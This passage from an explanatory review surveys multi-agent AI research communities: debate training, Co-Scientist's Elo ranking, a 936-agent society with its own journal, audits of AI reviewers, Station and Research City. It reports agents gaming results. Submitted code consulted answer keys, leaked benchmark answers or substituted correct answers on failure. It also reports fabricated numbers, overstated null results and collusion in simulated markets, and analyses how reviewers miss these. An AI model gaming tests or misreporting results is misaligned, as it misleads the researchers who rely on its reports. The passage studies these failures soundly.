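The models therefore reasoned better alone after learning to compare conflicting solutions, and the largest model showed the clearest gain. The results also depended on how the software chose the solutions. When it picked two at random, so that they often agreed, the largest model scored 54.8% alone and the middle one scored slightly lower than with ordinary training.

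The new method gives the model four or eight more graded attempts at each problem, which may explain some of the improvement. A fair test would give ordinary training the same number of extra attempts. It would also compare discussion with a vote over the same number of answers. With the largest model, five agents reached 61.6% after writing ten answers between them, while a vote over up to 32 independent answers reached 65.0%. A vote over ten would probably score between the initial five's 56.7% and 65.0%, so it isn't clear whether discussion or voting would do better.

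The model learned from arguments here because known answers showed which side was right. On a question with no known answer, developers could reward agreement with the majority instead, but training would then reinforce any error that most of the model's attempts share.

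## Communities of agents that review each other's research

The agents in those discussions worked on one question for a few rounds and then stopped. In a research community, an error that the first readers miss may be found later, when somebody tries to use the result. A community also has to decide whose work gets more computing time or recognition, and those decisions affect what its members try to do.

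### Ranking hypotheses in a tournament

Co-Scientist, which Google introduced in 2025, is closer to one research group than to a community, but its review process includes a competition between hypotheses. A scientist gives it a goal, such as finding new uses for existing drugs. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs. For the strongest hypotheses, the ranking agent writes out a debate about each pair before picking a winner. Other agents combine and refine the leading hypotheses, and one adds recurring criticisms to the other agents' instructions, without changing the models' weights.

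Each hypothesis has an *Elo rating*, a measure that chess players use. Before a match between A and B, the ratings imply how likely A is to win:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K limits how far one match can move a rating. Suppose A is rated 1,300, B is rated 1,200 and K is 32. A's expected score is 0.64. If B wins, A drops 20.5 points to 1,279.5 and B rises 20.5 points to 1,220.5. If A wins, A gains only 11.5 points and B loses 11.5, because A was already expected to win.

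Google's researchers checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for about 78% of the questions. This shows that the ranking agent can recognise good answers to questions people have already solved, but it may do worse on questions nobody has solved yet.

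An Elo rating can't establish that a hypothesis is true, because it depends only on the results of matches between hypotheses. A tournament among ten false hypotheses still produces a winner, and adding 500 points to every rating doesn't change the predicted match results. If the ranking agent prefers familiar ideas, running more matches will only make the ratings reflect that preference more precisely.

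Laboratory tests provide independent evidence. Some of the drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited cancer cells in culture. Drugs aimed at some of its proposed targets for liver fibrosis reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Co-Scientist also proposed that certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species by using the tails of different viruses. A team at Imperial College London had discovered this but not yet published it. However, the team had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, so part of the answer was available.

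Scientists helped choose which proposals to test, so these successes don't show how well a high rating predicts a successful experiment. To find out, researchers would have to test some low-rated hypotheses too, ideally without telling the experimenters how each was rated.

### A journal run by agents

Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors studied a much larger group in *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026). Maier (2026) describes the experiment in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a chat workspace and a server for *preprints*, which are papers released before formal review. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The whole group produced 936 studies with code and data. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but they were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

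In the last week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. At that price a community can afford to review every paper, but the reviews are useful only if they distinguish sound papers from flawed ones.

The journal's text-only referees, which read a manuscript but not its code, often couldn't tell a flawed draft from a corrected version that disclosed the limitation. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Such referees give an author little reason to admit a weakness. If an author earned one point whenever the referees didn't raise the objection, correcting the draft would increase its average reward from 5/16 to only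 6/16.

A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The other major criticisms may still have been correct without changing the main result. But an editor who rejected every paper with a major criticism would have rejected many whose conclusions held up, and ignoring the minor criticisms would have meant missing some serious errors.

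While the referees were offline, the editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found that in each one the code didn't match the claims. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third swapped in the right answer whenever an attempt failed. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

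More referees would not necessarily have found these problems, because many agents ran on the same model families and had the same blind spots. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) summarises a similar experience from a team in a recent protein design competition. The team reported that giving one agent the role of reviewer helped but didn't guarantee correctness, because the agents shared assumptions.

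### Errors that are visible in the text

Text-only review works better when the error is visible in the text. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors were subtle, such as a changed sign in a minor term, and others blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. They then tested twelve AI reviewers on the altered papers and on unaltered copies.

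The table shows the percentage of errors that five of the reviewers found in the astrophysics papers. The short prompt is one sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed prompt explains what to check and how. Claude Code is software that lets the Claude model run programs and fetch papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies with required checks.

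| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

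Tools helped Claude most with numbers and mathematics, where it could write a program to check a claim. But Claude Code didn't always use its tools. With the short prompt, it wrote no long programs and found only 28.8% of the errors. Even with the detailed prompt, it never fetched a cited paper to check the citation. Skepthical has to fetch the papers, which probably explains its lead on citations.

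That lead disappeared on the machine-learning papers, where Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors and Claude Code with the detailed prompt found 60.0%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned enough of that literature to recognise many false citations. Across all error types on these papers, GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt (81.1%) did about as well as Skepthical (76.7%).

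False alarms seem rarer here than at the agents' journal, but the two studies measured different things. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and a mostly automated panel judged only 2.8% of them clearly false. Most objections were therefore at least arguable, but nearly any paper might attract some, so an editor still has to decide which ones matter. Objections to mathematics needed the most caution. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

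A careful reader could also find the inserted errors in the paper or its references. If a program secretly consults the answer key but the manuscript describes the intended method, a reader can't find the problem there. The benchmark therefore doesn't contradict the poor results at the agents' journal, and it isn't presented as a measure of whether reviewers can judge a paper's novelty or interpretation.

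### Records that agree and are still wrong

The 936 agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved outputs, and confirmed every finding they tested. This is good evidence that the papers reported their outputs accurately, but the outputs could still be wrong.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested software that traces each number in a research report to its source. Dong made two reports, one accurate and one faulty, from each of 74 scientific programs that had passed their tests. In 49 of the faulty reports, the report, the results file and the program's log disagreed. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three. The software caught all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 consistent fabrications, and it flagged none of the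 accurate reports.

A language model from a different company than the one that wrote the programs flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, 21 of them for a sound reason. It usually worked out the result itself, and in one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. It also flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly accurate reports. In eight of these cases it had found a mistake in how Dong had prepared the report, and in the other four the model was wrong.

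Rerunning the programs caught all but four of the 74 faults, and those four involved numbers close to zero. Rerunning is therefore the most direct way to expose an invented result, but it can't reveal a mistake in the program. For example, the script at the agents' journal replaced failed attempts with correct answers, so it would produce the same impressive result every time.

The model did much worse at finding mistakes in ordinary programs. Dong gave it programs that had passed a set of visible tests but failed hidden ones. The model caught 10.7% of them in one reading and 30.0% in eight readings combined, but the eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. On scientific programs, rewording the task so that the model judged one step instead of the whole problem cut false alarms from 68.7% to 36.0%, but it also reduced the share of faulty programs caught from 87.7% to 72.8%.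 An auditor's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate and the instructions it received.

On datasets, the two kinds of check caught more faulty files together than either did alone. Software written from each dataset's documentation caught 92 of 140 faulty files, and the model caught 65. Together they caught 112, because the model detected some mixed-up units and swapped columns that the software missed. The model never detected duplicated rows, which the software was written to find. It also wrongly flagged four of the 140 clean files, while the software flagged none.

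### What the results mean

The weakest part of the 936 agents' work was interpreting results, even when the numbers were accurate. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. This is the same mistake as concluding from an imprecise analysis that vitamin D has nothing to do with depression. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The journal's reviewers noticed some of these problems, flagging exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of submissions.

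In the study, two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 similar human preprints on a 10-point scale, without knowing who wrote them. The agent papers scored 2.01 points higher on rigour and 2.08 higher on how well claims matched the evidence, but 0.39 lower on novelty and 0.30 lower on significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. But Maier points out that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones.

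The ratings may be unreliable because both judges read only the text. In a separate check, all 21 configurations of text-only judges failed a simple test that used text with its words scrambled.

Another comparison didn't rely on overall ratings. It covered *continual learning*, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The study's authors compared the agents' 125 main papers on this subject with 166 human papers from major conferences:

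| Contribution | Agent papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' papers diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves, without offering a solution. They differ from human conference papers partly because conferences tend to accept papers with new methods and improved results, whereas the agents' papers had passed no such filter. Preprints are a fairer comparison in that respect, and the agents' papers were only slightly less novel than those. Still, when agents and people studied the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

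The agents also built on one another's work less than the number of papers might suggest. Citation chains were no longer than chance would predict. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Shared scores let agents see which approach is currently ahead, but not whether another would do better with more work. Conformity in small discussions has a similar effect, but agents that see shared scores can abandon their own approach without anyone arguing against it.

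### Staying with a difficult question

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) adapts Station, a research environment that lets agents pursue different directions, for open-ended questions. Six agents from three model families choose their own topics, run experiments, and publish papers for one another to read. Because there is no score to maximise, Du and Chung worried that the agents would choose easy questions and persuade themselves that these were important.

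The system has two safeguards. A *Supervisor* agent makes each researcher agent submit a plan and stick to it for an agreed time, with few exceptions. Every 50 steps, the system prompts each agent to consider whether a human scientist would find its work important, and whether it is giving up too early. These safeguards make the agents question their choice of research, but don't reward them for refuting a result.

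Du and Chung tested the system on three recent papers, giving the agents each paper's question and materials but not its findings. The agents had no internet access. Before the runs, the researchers divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts, and afterwards they counted how many parts appeared in Station's final report with supporting evidence.

| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
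|---|---|---|---|
| Does a puzzle-playing agent form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple mathematical structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with a memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

The two other systems coordinate research centrally. The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover three different underlying models.

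Removing both safeguards reduced Station's result from 75.8% to 57.9%, which was still far above the other systems' results. Most of its lead must therefore come from something else, such as independent research directions, shared papers or the mixture of models. Du and Chung gave every system the same amount of time for experiments, but each of the other systems used only one company's models at a time, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

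The score also counts only findings that match the original paper, so adding false or trivial ones doesn't lower it. Recovering known findings is also easier to measure than making new ones. On two questions with no original paper to match, Station reached several conclusions that human researchers published after the models' training data ended. It also proposed a new explanation for why a trait sometimes fails to pass from one language model to another, and a way to restore the transfer. People picked these results out of the agents' output, and each question was run only once. The results are good signs that such a community can make discoveries, but they don't show how often it does.

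The agents struggled most with findings that required building on an earlier discovery. For example, they found signs of planning inside the puzzle-playing agent but missed that it plans both forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. They also spent a lot of effort on questions that people found uninteresting.

### Deciding what earns credit

In Research City, agents compete for computing time. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes this community of about ten thousand agents, a few hundred of which lead the research. A person called the mayor announces a topic and a budget. Lead researchers can submit proposals or explain why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges separately assess each proposal's method, value and boldness, and the highest-ranked proposals receive *credit* to spend on computing.

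Some lead researchers are *sceptics*, who propose replications and look for results that don't hold up. They compete for the same credit as everyone else and can't exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Asaria and colleagues hope this separation will keep sceptics from giving in to pressure, but they haven't compared the community with one without sceptics.

The community has produced at least one serious test of its own claims. Asked to improve the early training of language models, several laboratories studied *growth*, or starting a large model from a smaller trained one. An early paper reported a small gain but left open whether the computing used to train the small model should count. A laboratory not involved in the earlier work then proposed to rebuild the experiment and include that computing, and it reported a gain more than twice as large, enough to reach the same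 quality with about 30% less computing. Other laboratories tested the claim and didn't all agree, so the mayor has announced funding to settle the dispute.

The designers wanted this kind of challenge, and nobody had to assign it. But it is only an example. The papers have had no outside review, and Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared Research City with a centrally planned system or an unorganised group using the same resources.

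The rules for credit may matter as much as the roles. Suppose a community gives an author 1 point for a positive result, 0 for a null result and −1 for a claim that others expose as false. An author with a null result could present it as positive. If others expose this with probability r, the author's expected reward is

(1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r

Misreporting therefore earns more points on average than honest reporting unless reviewers catch it at least half the time. If an honest null result also earns 1 point, misreporting never earns more, even when nobody checks.

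The 936-agent society gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. Its agents cited both equally often, and only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This is consistent with the idea that equal credit could make failures easier to report, but it doesn't prove that the rule was responsible, because the society was also growing from one laboratory to 35 and the agents may have tested many hypotheses unlikely to be true.

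Giving null and positive results equal credit can also reward weak experiments, since they easily produce null results. A better rule might give a null result full credit only when the study is precise enough to rule out an effect of a meaningful size.

Research City awards credit to proposals before anyone knows the outcome, so a laboratory loses no credit if its experiment fails. But a researcher's reputation depends on successful projects, and the designers haven't settled whether a well-run study with a negative result counts as a success. If the judges can see reputations, the pressure to report positive results could return. The designers plan to counter this by using a lottery to choose among proposals near the funding cutoff.

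Corrections are harder to reward. In the first laboratory of the 936-agent society, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publishing them, making 32 corrections in total. Maier counts this among the good habits that arose without anyone imposing them. Rewarding each correction could encourage more of them, but an agent could then earn credit by announcing careless claims and correcting them afterwards.

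MoltJournal, which the social scientist Petter Törnberg launched in November 2026, rewards reviewing instead. As Torres explains, agents earn the right to publish only by writing reviews that an editor considers adequate, and the software draws each review panel from different model families where possible. The rule should ensure a steady supply of reviews, but their quality depends on what the editor can recognise. An editor that reads only text might reward a plausible objection as readily as a correct one.

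Building such rules into the software seems to work better than asking agents to behave well. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions against it made no reliable difference. But software can enforce only the rules its designers thought of. In one Research City project, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. If a sceptic made the same mistake, a single experiment could be recorded as both a discovery and its independent replication.
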